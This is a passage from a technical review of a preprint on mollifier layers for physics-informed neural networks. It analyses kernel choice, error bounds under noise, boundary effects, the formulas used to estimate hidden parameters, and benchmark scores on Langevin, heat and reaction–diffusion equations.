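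A kernel with k points a side covers k^d points in d dimensions, so seven points a side means 343 points in three dimensions and 2,401 in four (for example, three of space and one of time). A user could reduce the work by building the kernel as a product of one-dimensional bumps and convolving along one direction at a time, which takes 4 × 7 = 28 multiplications per point in four dimensions. The exponential bump in the preprint is radially symmetric and doesn't split up this way. The grid is the harder limit, because 100 points a side in four dimensions means evaluating the network at 100 million points.

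Bhartari and colleagues also name anisotropic grids, whose spacing differs between directions, as a weakness. If the points are 0.01 apart in x and 0.1 apart in y, a round kernel with a radius of 0.03 reaches three steps in x but doesn't reach the nearest neighbour in y, so it can't measure how the field changes in y. Stretching the kernel to match the grid would fix that, but it would smooth the field more in y than in x.

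Other methods use mollifiers without a regular grid. In *Enabling Automatic Differentiation with Mollified Graph Neural Operators*, Lin and colleagues (2025) worked on scattered points with neural operators, which are networks that learn to map one function to another. They used smooth weights to make the network's output suitable for autodiff, so their method keeps the spatial autodiff that the Penn layer removes. They report errors about a hundred times lower than those of machine-learning baselines with similar running times.

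At the edge of the region, part of the window extends past the grid. Many convolution programs fill the missing points with zeros by default. For a rod at a uniform 20 degrees and the seven-point kernel above, this gives a smoothed temperature of 12.7 degrees at the end point instead of 20. The rescaled weights give a slope of 5.8 degrees per step at the left end, where the true slope is zero.

One way around this is to leave the points near the edge out of the losses, but that discards much of a small grid. On a grid of 50 by 50 points, a seven-point kernel fits entirely inside at 44 by 44 of them, or 77%, and a fifteen-point kernel at only 52%. Alternatively, the network can supply values beyond the edge, since it accepts any coordinates. Those values affect û just inside the edge, so training constrains them to some extent, but there are no measurements to check them against directly.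 One could also design lopsided kernels that use only points inside the edge. Bhartari and colleagues list boundary-aware kernels as future work and don't describe how the current version fills the gap.

### Nonlinear terms

The identity covers derivatives of û itself. Some equations differentiate a nonlinear function of û, and these need a further step. The chromatin model is one of them. It contains the Laplacian of a chemical potential, a quantity whose variation drives the diffusion:

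μ = −φ_e + φ_h(M − φ_h)(M − 2φ_h) − ℓ²∇²φ_d

Here φ_h and φ_e are the volume fractions of densely packed and open chromatin, and φ_d is φ_h − φ_e. The constant M is the value of φ_h in the dense phase, and ℓ sets the width of the boundary between the phases. The Laplacian of the last term contains the Laplacian of the Laplacian of φ_d, which the layer can compute by convolving the raw output with fourth derivatives of the bump.

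The middle term multiplies out to a cubic in φ_h. One can't simply cube the raw output and convolve the result with ∇²η_δ, because cubing before averaging gives a different result from cubing afterwards. For example, two equally weighted raw outputs of 1 and 3 have an average of 2, whose cube is 8, but the average of their cubes is 14.

One solution is the chain rule. For any smooth function p of a field φ,

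∇²p(φ) = p′(φ)∇²φ + p″(φ)|∇φ|²

The layer supplies φ, its gradient ∇φ and its Laplacian. Arithmetic on these values at each grid point then gives the Laplacian of p(φ), which is exact for the smoothed field apart from errors in the sums.

The other solution is to compute μ at every grid point and convolve it with ∇²η_δ. This works for any formula and needs no kernels beyond second order, but it smooths the field twice and doubles the width of the border affected by the edge of the grid. On the 50-by-50 grid, only 38 by 38 points, or 58%, would be unaffected. The preprint doesn't specify which approach the group took. An equation that differentiates the parameter field would similarly need a separate mollifier for λ̂. The heat equation in the tests doesn't need one because λ is outside the Laplacian.

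## Noise, blur and the choice of kernel

Users of a mollifier layer have to choose the width of its kernel. A wider kernel removes more noise but also more real detail. In the heated rod example, the true temperature is sin(πx) and the readings contain an error of 0.001 sin(100x). Averaging a sine wave with a symmetric kernel only changes its height, so it is easy to calculate the effect of smoothing the readings with the exponential bump before differentiating them twice.

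| Kernel radius δ | Error from the ripple, relative to the true peak | True second derivative lost to blur |
|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 101% | 0 |
| 0.03 | 45% | 0.07% |
| 0.1 | about 3% | 0.8% |
| 0.3 | under 0.2% | 7% |

A radius of 0.1 works well here because the true temperature varies slowly and the error varies fast. But a kernel shrinks real ripples as much as false ones of the same spacing. The second rod, whose diffusivity swings between 0.67 and 2, has real ripples of that spacing in the curvature of its temperature. Smoothing with a radius of 0.1 shrinks them by about 97%. Even with perfect thermometers, the diffusivity computed from the smoothed temperature would stay within about 3% of 1 everywhere.

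### How the error depends on the width

Suppose the measured field is g = u + n, where the error n is at most ε in magnitude. The slope of the smoothed data is then u′ * η_δ + n * η_δ′, by the convolution identity. Subtracting the true slope u′ leaves a blur error, u′ * η_δ − u′, and a noise error, n * η_δ′.

The blur error is the difference between u′ at a point and the weighted average of u′ over the window centred there. If u′ changes by at most K per unit of distance, its value at a distance r from the centre differs from its value at the centre by at most Kr. The average distance from the centre, weighted by the exponential bump, is 0.33δ, so the blur error is at most 0.33Kδ.

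The noise error is at most ε times the area under |η_δ′|. Since the bump rises from zero to its peak and falls back again, this area is twice the height of the peak, or 1.66/δ. Altogether,

error in the slope ≤ 0.33Kδ + 1.66ε/δ

For the rod, K is π² and ε is 0.001. The bound is smallest when the width δ is 0.022, where it is 0.15, or about 5% of the steepest slope. Both the best width and the resulting bound are proportional to √ε, so thermometers 100 times as accurate would reduce the bound only tenfold.

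*On Numerical Differentiation Algorithms for Nonlinear Estimation* (Diop, Grizzle and Chaplais, 2000) gives an example in which a smaller measurement error makes the unsmoothed slope worse. The error is σ sin(2πt/σ²), which oscillates faster as its amplitude σ shrinks. Its derivative reaches 2π/σ, so reducing the measurement error from 0.01 to 0.001 increases the error in the slope from about 630 to 6,300. With a kernel of fixed width, the noise error in the slope is at most 1.66σ/δ, which shrinks with σ.

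The blur error is often smaller than the bound. If u′ is smooth, its changes on the two sides of the window partly cancel, and the error is close to 0.079δ² times the third derivative of u. Acosta and Mejía (2014), in *Stable Computations by Discrete Mollification*, accordingly give the total error as proportional to either ε/δ + δ or ε/δ + δ², and conclude that the width should depend on the noise level.

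Each time the bump is differentiated, it gains another factor of 1/δ. The noise error is at most 7.2ε/δ² for the second derivative and proportional to ε/δ⁴ for the fourth. Halving the width can therefore make the noise in a fourth derivative sixteen times as large. If the blur is proportional to δ, the smallest achievable error in the nth derivative is proportional to ε^(1/(n+1)). Reducing that error tenfold requires measurements 100 times as accurate for a first derivative, 1,000 times for a second and 100,000 times for a fourth. If the blur is instead proportional to δ², the figure for the fourth derivative falls to 1,000. A mollifier makes high derivatives computable from noisy data, but they remain much harder to estimate accurately than low ones.

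### The preprint's error bound

The preprint by Bhartari and colleagues gives a guarantee for slopes computed from noisy readings on a grid with spacing h. The procedure is to smooth the readings and then take differences between neighbours, and the guarantee is

error in the slope ≤ C₁δ + C₂(h + ε)

where C₁ and C₂ do not depend on δ, h or ε. The noise term has no factor of 1/δ, so the bound can't be right. Suppose the true field is zero, and the readings are −ε everywhere to the left of some point and +ε everywhere to the right. On a fine grid, the smoothed slope at that point is 1.66ε/δ. With ε = 0.001, it is 0.166 for a radius of 0.01 and 1.66 for a radius of 0.001. The true slope is zero, so the error grows as the kernel narrows, whereas the stated bound shrinks.

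The preprint recommends δ ≈ √h because this "balances bias and variance". But narrowing the kernel always lowers the printed bound, so δ = h would do better than δ = √h. The recommendation makes sense only if the second term is C₂(h + ε)/δ, which rises as δ falls. The preprint does mention the missing factor, 1/δ, as the size of the "backward operator norm", which is the most that smoothing and then differentiating can magnify an error.

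The factor was lost in the appendix, where one line bounds the difference between the slope of the smoothed noisy data and the slope of the smoothed true field by Ch². This bound omits the noise, which can add up to 1.66ε/δ to the difference. The appendix then extends the bound to nth derivatives as C(δ + h + ε), where the ε term lacks a factor of 1/δⁿ.

The preprint cites theorems by Murio, Mejía and Zhan (1998), in *Discrete mollification and automatic numerical differentiation*. Two of these mathematicians later restated the error bounds, referring to the 1998 paper and to Murio's earlier books for the proofs. In the notation used here, Murio and Mejía (2008), in *Source terms identification for time fractional diffusion equation*, give these:

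| Quantity computed from noisy readings | Error bound |
|---|---|
| Smoothed value | C(δ + ε + h) |
| First derivative | C(δ + (ε + h)/δ) |
| Second derivative | C(δ + (ε + h)/δ²) |

Taking differences between neighbouring values adds a term equal to h² times a constant that depends on δ. The preprint's bound for the slope therefore has the same form as Murio and Mejía's bound for the smoothed value.

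Restoring the factor also changes the advice about kernel width. If the noise level ε stays fixed while the grid spacing h shrinks, setting δ = √h keeps narrowing the kernel, and the noise term ε/δ grows tenfold for every hundredfold reduction in h. Independent random errors partly cancel, but the error still grows about threefold. For second derivatives, Murio and Mejía choose δ = (ε + h)^(1/3), which stops shrinking once h is well below ε. The equivalent choice for first derivatives is √(ε + h), which is close to √h only if ε is small compared with h.

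The treatment of the blur term also has a smaller gap. The preprint assumes a limit on how fast u changes, but the argument requires a limit on how fast the slope of u changes. For example, the slope of sin(kx)/k never exceeds 1, but if k = 5/δ, the exponential bump flattens the function almost completely. The estimated slope at x = 0 is then near 0 instead of 1, however small δ is.

Murio's method uses no neural network. According to Acosta and Mejía, Paolo Manselli and Keith Miller introduced it in 1980, and Diego Murio, Miller's doctoral student, developed it further. The kernel is a Gaussian bell curve cut off at three times its width parameter, and each weight is the integral of the curve over one grid cell. Murio and Mejía used the method to find an unknown heat source from noisy temperatures, and chose the kernel width with an automatic rule. In a test with a source that oscillated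 in space, the relative error was 2.6% to 3.7%, excluding a strip along each edge. The error hardly changed when they raised the noise from 0.001 to 0.05, so noise was probably not the main limit on accuracy.

### How the noise can come back

These theorems are about smoothing measurements, whereas a mollifier layer smooths the network's raw output ĝ. The data loss then compares the smoothed output û with the noisy measurements. If training makes û match them exactly, the derivatives of û are the derivatives of the noisy measurements, however wide the kernel is. To fit them exactly, the network must produce a raw output whose smoothed version equals the measurements, which undoes the smoothing and is called deconvolution.

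On the rod, a kernel of radius 0.1 shrinks the ripple to about 3% of its height. The network's raw output can offset this with a ripple of 0.03, thirty times the measurement error. The smoothed output then contains the full ripple of 0.001, and its second derivative is again off by 10. Penn Engineering describes smoothing the network's output, not the data.

The corrected bound would apply to the layer if the raw output always stayed within ε of the true field, but the loss does not enforce this. With perfect measurements, the raw output overshoots the true peaks, which can cancel the blur entirely and give the right derivatives. So neither the blur term nor the noise term applies directly to a trained model.

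The layer does make noise harder to learn. If gradient descent adjusted the raw outputs directly, the kernel would shrink both the ripple's effect on û and the gradient that corrects it to 3%, so û would fit the ripple about 900 times more slowly than without the layer. For û to contain an equally high ripple with a third of the spacing, the raw output would need a ripple of at least 0.59, more than half the rod's peak temperature. A network that tends to produce smooth functions may never learn such a ripple in a limited number of training steps.

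This protection depends on the network, the optimiser and the length of training as well as on δ. Bhartari and colleagues trained with Adam, which rescales the gradients, so the factor of 900 wouldn't apply exactly to their models. The residual loss may add little protection, because λ̂ can vary from point to point to make up for errors in the derivatives. One could measure the protection by training the same mollified model on noisy readings for increasing lengths of time and checking whether its derivatives start to get worse while the data loss is still falling.

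### The kernel tests

Bhartari and colleagues compared kernels of different shapes and sizes on the Langevin equation, where the hidden force fluctuated randomly around a constant mean. The "noise" in these tests is part of the force, so a good model should reproduce it. The tests therefore show which kernels preserve fast variation, not which best suppress measurement errors.

Various combinations of kernel shape and size gave an accurate mean but differed in how well they captured the fluctuations. For the quadratic kernel R² − x², sizes of 10 to 15 points worked best. Larger kernels did worse when the fluctuations were large, and smaller ones missed the finer variations. The grid spacing was 0.01, so the best kernels spanned roughly a tenth of the time interval. The rule δ ≈ √h would give a radius of 0.1, or a full width of 21 points, but it fixes the width only up to a constant factor,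 so the smaller sizes are consistent with it.

Blur can explain why large kernels did worse than medium ones, but not why small kernels did, since a small kernel should preserve fine variation better. One possible cause is error from sampling the kernel at only a few points. With seven points, slope weights sampled from the quadratic kernel give 160% of the true slope if the program includes the two edge points and 57% if it leaves them out. With fifteen points, the figures are 123% and 80%. The size of this error in the tests is unclear without the preprint's summation rule.

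The group also found that low-order polynomials captured the fluctuations better than high-order ones. A quartic kernel, (R² − x²)², puts more of its weight near the centre than a quadratic one of the same radius, so it blurs slow variation less. But it blurs fast variation more. When kR is well above 5, the quadratic kernel typically leaves about 3/(kR)² of a ripple sin(kx), and the quartic about 15/(kR)³. With a radius of 0.05, the fastest ripple that the grid can represent has a kR of about 16, and the quadratic kernel leaves about three times as much of it as the quartic does. The network can then reproduce the fluctuations with a smaller raw ripple. If this explanation is right, the quadratic kernel did well because it filters fast ripples poorly, which would be a disadvantage with noisy measurements. Bhartari and colleagues say that the best order and size may be different for other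 functions.

### Lanczos's derivative and the Savitzky–Golay filter

With a total weight of one, the quadratic kernel is 3(R² − x²)/(4R³), and its slope is −3x/(2R³). Convolving the raw output with this slope gives

û′(x) = (3/(2R³)) ∫ t ĝ(x + t) dt, with t running from −R to R

Cornelius Lanczos published this formula for differentiating by integration in 1956. It gives the slope of the straight line that best fits ĝ over the window by least squares, so a mollifier layer with a quadratic kernel returns the slope of that line around each point. The blur error is about R²/10 times the third derivative, and the noise error is at most 1.5ε/R. Both are close to the figures for the exponential bump.

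Diekema and Koornwinder (2011), in *Differentiation by integration using orthogonal polynomials, a survey*, trace the formula back to a 1938 paper by Cioranescu. Haslam-Jones in 1953, Lanczos in 1956, and Abraham Savitzky and Marcel Golay in 1964 all published versions of it without citing the earlier ones. Savitzky and Golay, who worked on spectroscopy, fitted their lines and polynomials to points on a grid. For seven points with spacing h, the slope is

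[3(u₃ − u₋₃) + 2(u₂ − u₋₂) + (u₁ − u₋₁)] / (28h)

where u₃ is the reading three steps to the right and u₋₃ the reading three steps to the left. For the earlier readings of 14 to 26 degrees, this gives (36 + 16 + 4)/28 = 2 degrees per step, which is exactly right without any rescaling.

If the readings have independent random errors with standard deviation σ, the filter's slope estimate has a standard deviation of √28 σ/(28h), or 0.19σ/h, because the squares of the weights 3, 2, 1, −1, −2 and −3 add up to 28. The central difference, (u₁ − u₋₁)/(2h), has a standard deviation of 0.71σ/h, so the filter's noise is 1/√14, or about 27%, of the central difference's. For the curve x³, whose true slope at zero is 0, the central difference gives h² and the filter gives 7h², so the filter's leading blur error is seven times as large.

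On the rod, with readings 0.01 apart and random errors of 0.001, the two methods compare as follows.

| | Central difference | Seven-point filter |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the slope | 0.071 | 0.019 |
| Largest blur error | 0.0005 | 0.0036 |

Here the filter is clearly better. With thermometers 100 times as accurate, the noise would fall to 0.0007 for the central difference and 0.0002 for the filter, and the central difference would be better.

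He and Kang (2026), in *PDE Identification Using Noise Adaptive Differentiation in Strong Form (S-IDENT)*, also choose the window automatically, picking the length that minimises an estimate of the mean squared error computed from the noisy data alone. The estimate is the sum of two terms. The misfit between the smoothed values and the data grows if the window is too wide, while a penalty for how strongly each smoothed value depends on its own reading grows if the window is too narrow. In an example with a third derivative, this gave windows of 39, 47 and 61 points for noise levels of 0%, 1% and 5%. Bhartari and colleagues couldn't apply this formula unchanged, because in a mollified model the smoothed output depends on the readings through training rather than through fixed weights.

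The quadratic kernel works for slopes but not for higher derivatives, because it has a kink at each edge, where its own slope jumps. Inside the window, its second derivative is the constant −3/(2R³). A program that uses only this formula gets a second derivative of −3/R² times the average raw output. With a radius of 3 centimetres, a rod at a uniform 20 degrees would appear to have a curvature of −6.7 degrees per square centimetre. Finer sampling doesn't help, because the formula leaves out the two kinks. The correct result includes them:

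û″(x) = (3/R²) × [the mean of ĝ(x − R) and ĝ(x + R), minus the average of ĝ over the window]

This is zero for a uniform temperature, but half of it depends on two single values that the kernel has not smoothed. The fourth derivative is worse because it contains the first and second derivatives of ĝ at the edges, which the layer is supposed to make unnecessary. The quartic kernel has no kink and can handle second derivatives, but it fails in the same way for fourth derivatives. The exponential bump does not have this limit, and Bhartari and colleagues used it for the Langevin and heat benchmarks, even though a low-order polynomial had done better in their kernel tests.

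## Solving the equation for the unknown parameter

A mollified model can estimate the hidden parameter in two ways. The network can output λ̂ directly, as an ordinary PINN does. *Inverse Problems for Partial Differential Equations with Jump Discontinuities in Coefficients* (2025), for example, uses a main network for u and a subnetwork for the varying coefficient. Alternatively, one can train the model, substitute û and its derivatives into the equation, and solve for λ. For ∂u/∂t = λD[u], this gives λ = (∂û/∂t)/D[û].

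Bhartari and colleagues prefer to solve the equation for the parameter wherever its form allows. They argue that λ̂ tends to be too smooth to follow a rapidly varying parameter, while the data loss forces û to follow the measurements. But the formula uses the derivatives of û, which can be inaccurate even when û fits the measurements closely, as the example of the two rods showed.

### The three formulas

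The Langevin test has the simplest equation, ∂u/∂t = u + λ(t), where u is a velocity and λ the unknown force. Subtracting u from both sides gives

λ = ∂u/∂t − u

If the velocity is 2 and rising at a rate of 0.7, the force is −1.3. Calculating the force involves no division, so an error of 0.1 in the rate causes an error of 0.1 in the force, whatever the force is.

For the heated plate, 0 = λ∇²u + m again gives

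λ = −m/∇²u

The reaction–diffusion test uses the chromatin model in its steady state:

∇²μ + 2(λφ_e − φ_h) = 0

As before, φ_h and φ_e are the volume fractions of dense and open chromatin, and μ is the chemical potential. The unknown λ is the rate at which open chromatin becomes dense, in units that make the reverse rate 1. Halving the equation and rearranging it gives

λ = (φ_h − ½∇²μ)/φ_e

With φ_h = 0.4, φ_e = 0.3 and ∇²μ = 0.2, the rate is (0.4 − 0.1)/0.3 = 1. The network outputs only the difference φ_h − φ_e. Finding each fraction also requires the fraction of nucleoplasm, the remaining material, because the three add up to one.

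These formulas make the residual exactly zero for any û, so a zero residual is not evidence that the estimate is correct. They also can't replace λ̂ during training, because the residual loss would always be zero and the network would learn from the data loss alone.

The gap between the two estimates depends on the residual that remains after training with λ̂. In the Langevin problem, the gap equals the residual, so a residual loss of 0.04 means the two forces typically differ by 0.2. In the plate problem, the gap equals the residual divided by the Laplacian. If training reduced the residual to zero everywhere, the two estimates would be equal wherever the Laplacian isn't zero.

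### Small denominators

On the plate, a Laplacian that is 10% too large makes the estimated diffusivity 9% too small, and one that is 50% too small doubles it. Errors in the Laplacian bias the estimate even when they average to zero. If the true diffusivity is 1, and half the computed Laplacians are 50% too large and half are 50% too small, the estimates are 0.67 and 2, which average 1.33.

An error of fixed size in the Laplacian distorts the estimated diffusivity most where the true Laplacian is small. The first heated rod has a diffusivity of 1 throughout, and the second derivative of its temperature is −π² sin(πx), which shrinks in magnitude towards the ends. The table shows the diffusivity that the formula gives when the computed second derivative is off by 0.5.

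| Position x | True second derivative | Estimate if the computed value is 0.5 too high | Estimate if it is 0.5 too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −9.87 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.05 | −1.54 | 1.48 | 0.76 |
| 0.01 | −0.31 | −1.63 | 0.38 |

At the ends, the heat source and the second derivative are both zero, so the equation holds for every value of λ, and more precise arithmetic can't help. An experimenter can avoid this by heating the whole plate. The Laplacian equals −m/λ, so it is also small where the diffusivity is high. With equal heating, the same error in the Laplacian has about a thousand times the relative effect in copper that it has in wood.

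The chromatin formula has the same weakness where there is little open chromatin. An error of 0.1 in ∇²μ changes the estimated rate by 0.17 if φ_e is 0.3, but by 1.7 if φ_e is 0.03. ∇²μ also contains fourth derivatives of the network's output, which are the hardest to compute accurately.

Medical imaging has long used a similar formula. In magnetic resonance elastography, a device sends vibrations through the body, and a scanner records how the tissue moves. According to *Cardiovascular Magnetic Resonance Elastography*, the most direct way to calculate stiffness at each point of the image is

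G = −ρω²U/∇²U

where G is the shear modulus (a measure of stiffness), ρ the density, ω the angular frequency of the vibration and U the displacement. The review notes that the second derivatives make this sensitive to noise, but also reports that the method recovered stiffness accurately in an artificial heart.

Standing waves have nodes, where the tissue hardly moves and both U and its Laplacian are close to zero, so dividing one by the other is unreliable there. *Rapid Stiffness Mapping in Soft Biologic Tissues With Micrometer Resolution* deals with this by measuring two components of the motion at several frequencies and summing the magnitudes in the numerator and denominator separately before dividing. This helps because a node at one frequency is usually not a node at another.

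The same approach would work for the rod. Suppose a second experiment uses a heat source that is 8 at x = 0.01, so the true second derivative there is −8. If both computed second derivatives are 0.5 too high, they are 0.19 and −7.5. Dividing the sum of the sources by the sum of the derivatives' magnitudes gives 8.31/7.69 = 1.08, whereas the first experiment alone gave −1.63. With only one experiment, one could add up the values at neighbouring points instead, but this would blur λ.

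### Equations that don't allow this step

The formula requires an equation that one can solve for λ at each point separately. This fails if the equation also contains derivatives of λ, as it does for a real plate made of several materials. If the heat capacity is uniform, conservation of energy gives

∇·(λ∇u) + m = 0, or λ∇²u + ∇λ·∇u + m = 0

The preprint's heat equation omits the middle term, which is the product of the slopes of λ and the temperature. Suppose that at some point on a rod the diffusivity λ is 1 and rises by 0.5 per unit of distance, while the temperature has a slope of 2 and a second derivative of −4. Under the full equation, the heat source is 4 − 1 = 3, and the simple formula gives a diffusivity of 3/4 instead of 1. The heat test therefore checks whether a method can solve the equation as written, but the simple formula would be wrong for many real plates.

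Some elastography methods explicitly make the same simplification. Martin, Schattenfroh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Physics-Informed Deep Learning for Shear Wave Speed Estimation in MR Elastography* that treating tissue as locally uniform lets researchers ignore the derivatives of its stiffness. They add that many finite-element and neural-network methods don't need this assumption.

With the middle term included, λ obeys its own differential equation, and solving it generally requires some values of λ to start from, such as those along an edge. *Numerical Analysis of Unsupervised Learning Approaches for Parameter Identification in PDEs* (2025) analyses methods that fit the whole coefficient at once in a closely related problem. Its error estimate weights each point by a|∇u|² + fu, where a is the true coefficient and f the source. Where the temperature is level and there is no source,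 the weight is zero and the estimate places no limit on the error, so these methods avoid the division but still need informative data.

Some unknowns can't be solved for point by point. *Learning functional components of PDEs from data using neural networks* (2026) studies equations for populations whose members attract or repel one another, where the unknown can be the strength of the interaction at each distance. The equation at each point then involves the whole interaction function, so the study looks for a function under which the observed steady state reproduces itself. This also avoids differentiating noisy data.

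If λ and m are both unknown on the plate, a single steady temperature field can determine only their ratio, because doubling both leaves the temperature unchanged.

### Which change improved the estimates?

Bhartari and colleagues call their comparisons of each network with and without the layer "direct ablation studies", meaning tests that change one component at a time. For the parameter scores, this description is accurate only if both versions estimated λ in the same way. If the plain networks used λ̂ and the mollified ones used the formula, the difference in scores reflects both the added layer and the change in estimation method.

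The preprint never states which estimate it scored for the plain networks, but several details suggest it was λ̂. In the Langevin test, it credits the better result to the mollified PINN "combined with our parameter estimation scheme" and doesn't mention the scheme for the plain PINN. It also describes the other two architectures, PirateNet and PINNsFormer, as each having a separate output for λ̂.

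The heat results suggest the same thing. The plain PINN's Laplacian had a correlation of only 0.16 with the truth, yet its average diffusivities had a correlation of 0.81 with the true averages. Dividing by such a poor Laplacian would probably produce huge outliers that ruin the averages. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a Laplacian can correlate poorly with the truth without coming close to zero, and the group may have removed outliers.

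Penn Engineering attributes the improvement to replacing repeated autodiff and doesn't mention the formula. The ambiguity affects how much of the gain in parameter accuracy one can credit to the layer. It doesn't affect the Laplacian scores, which are the same whichever estimate of λ one uses, and it shouldn't matter much for time and memory, since the formula takes only a little arithmetic after training.

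Settling this would require no new training if the group kept its models. Each trained model should provide both λ̂ and û, so one could score both estimates with and without the layer. The formula would probably do badly on the plain PINN's heat solution, given its Laplacian. The mollified PINN's λ̂ would be more informative. If it were nearly as accurate as the formula, most of the improvement would be due to the layer.

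### The same estimate without a network

If there is a measurement at every grid point, one can skip the network altogether:

1. Smooth the measurements and compute their derivatives with a mollifier or a Savitzky–Golay filter.
2. Put the results into the formula for λ.

For the first heated rod and its rippled readings, a mollifier of radius 0.1 leaves an error of about 0.3 in the second derivative, plus a slight blur. In the middle of the rod, the estimated diffusivity is within about 4% of the correct value. At x = 0.1, where the true second derivative is only a third as large, the estimate can be off by up to about 12%. Closer to the ends, the kernel extends past the rod. With readings 0.01 apart and kernel weights corrected as described earlier, the whole calculation takes about 2,000 multiplications and requires no training.

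Murio and Mejía found their unknown heat source this way, by subtracting the diffusion term from the time derivative. In a test with a smoothly varying source on a grid of 101 by 257 points, the relative error away from the edges was between 3.6% and 6.3%. Because their formula subtracts rather than divides, it is more like the Langevin problem than the plate problem. Olivar Robayo and Granada Díaz use difference quotients and mollification to find thermal conductivity from noisy data. In elastography, according to *Stiffness reconstruction methods for MR elastography*, one of the first direct methods fitted polynomials to the measured motion to get its derivatives.

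Elastography researchers have also tried replacing the formula with a network. *Deep Learning-Driven Inversion Framework for Shear Modulus Estimation in Magnetic Resonance Elastography* (Iftikhar, Ahmad and Kolipaka, 2025) describes one trained on simulated pairs of tissue motion and stiffness, because the Laplacian made the standard method too sensitive to noise. Unlike a PINN, this network learns from examples with known stiffness.

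Bhartari and colleagues compare their models only with other neural networks. An obvious baseline for the Langevin tests, which had a measurement at every grid point, would have been to smooth the data directly. If the heat data were also complete and noise-free, they wouldn't even need smoothing. At the preprint's spacing of 0.005, the three-point difference formula used earlier for the metal rod gives the second derivative of sin(πx) to within about 0.002%, apart from rounding. Without such a baseline, we can't tell from a correlation of 0.99 whether the problem needed a network.

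The case for a network is stronger when measurements are sparse. The preprint describes the heat problem as sparsely sampled, but doesn't state which of its scores come from the tests with measurements at only 10% of the points. At that density, a window of seven by seven grid points contains about five measurements on average, but fitting a quadratic surface takes at least six, one for each coefficient. A larger window would contain enough measurements but blur more detail. A network can fit all the measurements with one function and supply values at every grid point for the mollifier to use. Splines and other interpolation methods can do this too, but a PINN also uses the equation to fill the gaps.

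How much the equation helps depends on what we assume about λ. If the rod's diffusivity is the same everywhere, its temperature is sin(πx)/λ, and one thermometer in the middle is enough to estimate λ. A reading of 1, accurate to 0.001, gives λ to within about 0.1% without any differentiation. But if λ can vary freely from point to point, almost any temperature curve that bends downwards between two thermometers satisfies the equation for some positive λ. The equation then barely constrains the temperature between them unless something restricts λ. In a PINN, the smoothness of λ̂ provides that restriction, but Bhartari and colleagues give the same smoothness as a reason for using the formula instead.

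## The benchmark tests on three equations

Bhartari and colleagues tested the layer on simulated data, so they knew the true parameter and could score each estimate against it. The layer helped most on the fourth-order reaction–diffusion equation, where a mollified PINN trained ten times as fast as a plain one and recovered the hidden rate far more accurately. On the heat equation, it greatly improved the PINN's estimates but barely changed PirateNet's. On the Langevin equation, it saved some time but slightly lowered most of the accuracy scores.

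### The problems and the networks

The Langevin equation describes a particle slowed by drag and pushed by random molecular collisions. The version in the tests, ∂u/∂t = u + λ(t), reverses the sign of the drag term, so the term speeds the particle up instead of slowing it down. Over the test interval from 0 to 1, this multiplies a starting velocity by only 2.7. Because the velocity depends on time alone, this is an ordinary differential equation rather than a PDE. The group tried a constant force and a time-varying one, each with and without white noise.

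The heat problem is the steady heated plate, with constant diffusivity in one version and varying diffusivity in another. For the reaction–diffusion problem, the group simulated chromatin until it settled, then had each network infer the reaction rate at every point from the final pattern.

The PINN is an improved version of the original, with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and layer normalisation, which rescales the values in each layer to a standard mean and spread. PirateNet, which Sifan Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, consists of blocks of three layers. A trainable number in each block controls how much the block changes its input. In the original PirateNet design, this number starts at zero, so the network begins shallow and gains depth as it trains.

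PINNsFormer, by Zhiyuan Zhao, Xueying Ding and Aditya Prakash, is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. It expands each point into a short sequence of successive times and learns relations between them. The heat and reaction–diffusion tests have no time variable, so they make little use of this design. The group also reduced the network to a single small layer for these two tests.

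| | Langevin | Heat | Reaction–diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Grid spacing | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| PINN | 7 layers of 1,000 neurons, ReLU | 10 layers of 250, tanh | 10 layers of 250, tanh |
| PirateNet | 8 blocks, 256 wide | 8 blocks, 256 wide | 8 blocks, 256 wide |
| PINNsFormer | 4 layers, 64 wide | 1 layer, 32 wide | 1 layer, 32 wide |
| Points per batch | 200 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
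| Epochs (passes through the data) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |

The group trained the PINN and PirateNet with and without the layer, but PINNsFormer only without it, so their description of the layer as "architecture-agnostic" is based on two architectures. Each run used one computer with four Nvidia Tesla K80 cards, a 2014 model with two GPUs per card.

### Accuracy

The scores are correlation coefficients. For true values Xᵢ with mean X̄ and estimates Yᵢ with mean Ȳ,

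r = Σ(Xᵢ − X̄)(Yᵢ − Ȳ) / √[Σ(Xᵢ − X̄)² Σ(Yᵢ − Ȳ)²]

A score of 1 means the estimates rise and fall exactly in step with the true values, and 0 means they have no linear relation to them. In the table, "average" compares the parameter's estimated mean with its true mean, and "variation" compares its estimated changes over time or space with the true changes.

| Equation | Score | PINN | PINN + layer | PirateNet | PirateNet + layer | PINNsFormer |
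|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langevin | Average | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| | Variation | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| Heat | Average | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.73 |
| | Variation | 0.21 | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| | Laplacian | 0.16 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Reaction–diffusion | Average | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| | Variation | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
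| | Laplacian | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.01 |

The reaction–diffusion results are the strongest evidence for the layer, because both architectures improved on every score. The squared correlation between the estimated and true reaction rates gives the share of the variation in the true rate that a straight-line fit to the estimates explains. Adding the layer raised this share from 3% to 71% with the PINN and from 6% to 83% with PirateNet. PINNsFormer, the best network without the layer, reached 22%. The table has no separate score for the fourth derivatives, so the evidence that the layer handles them well is indirect.

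On the heat equation, the mollified PINN was nearly perfect, while the mollified PirateNet explained only 4% of the variation in diffusivity. PirateNet may have failed to learn this problem at all, since even without the mollifier layer its score for the average diffusivity was 0.13, against the PINN's 0.81. The table doesn't show how well each network fitted the temperature, which would help settle this. Training failures are common enough in PINNs that *LIGO-PINN* (Anurag, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) proposes learning better starting weights to reduce them.

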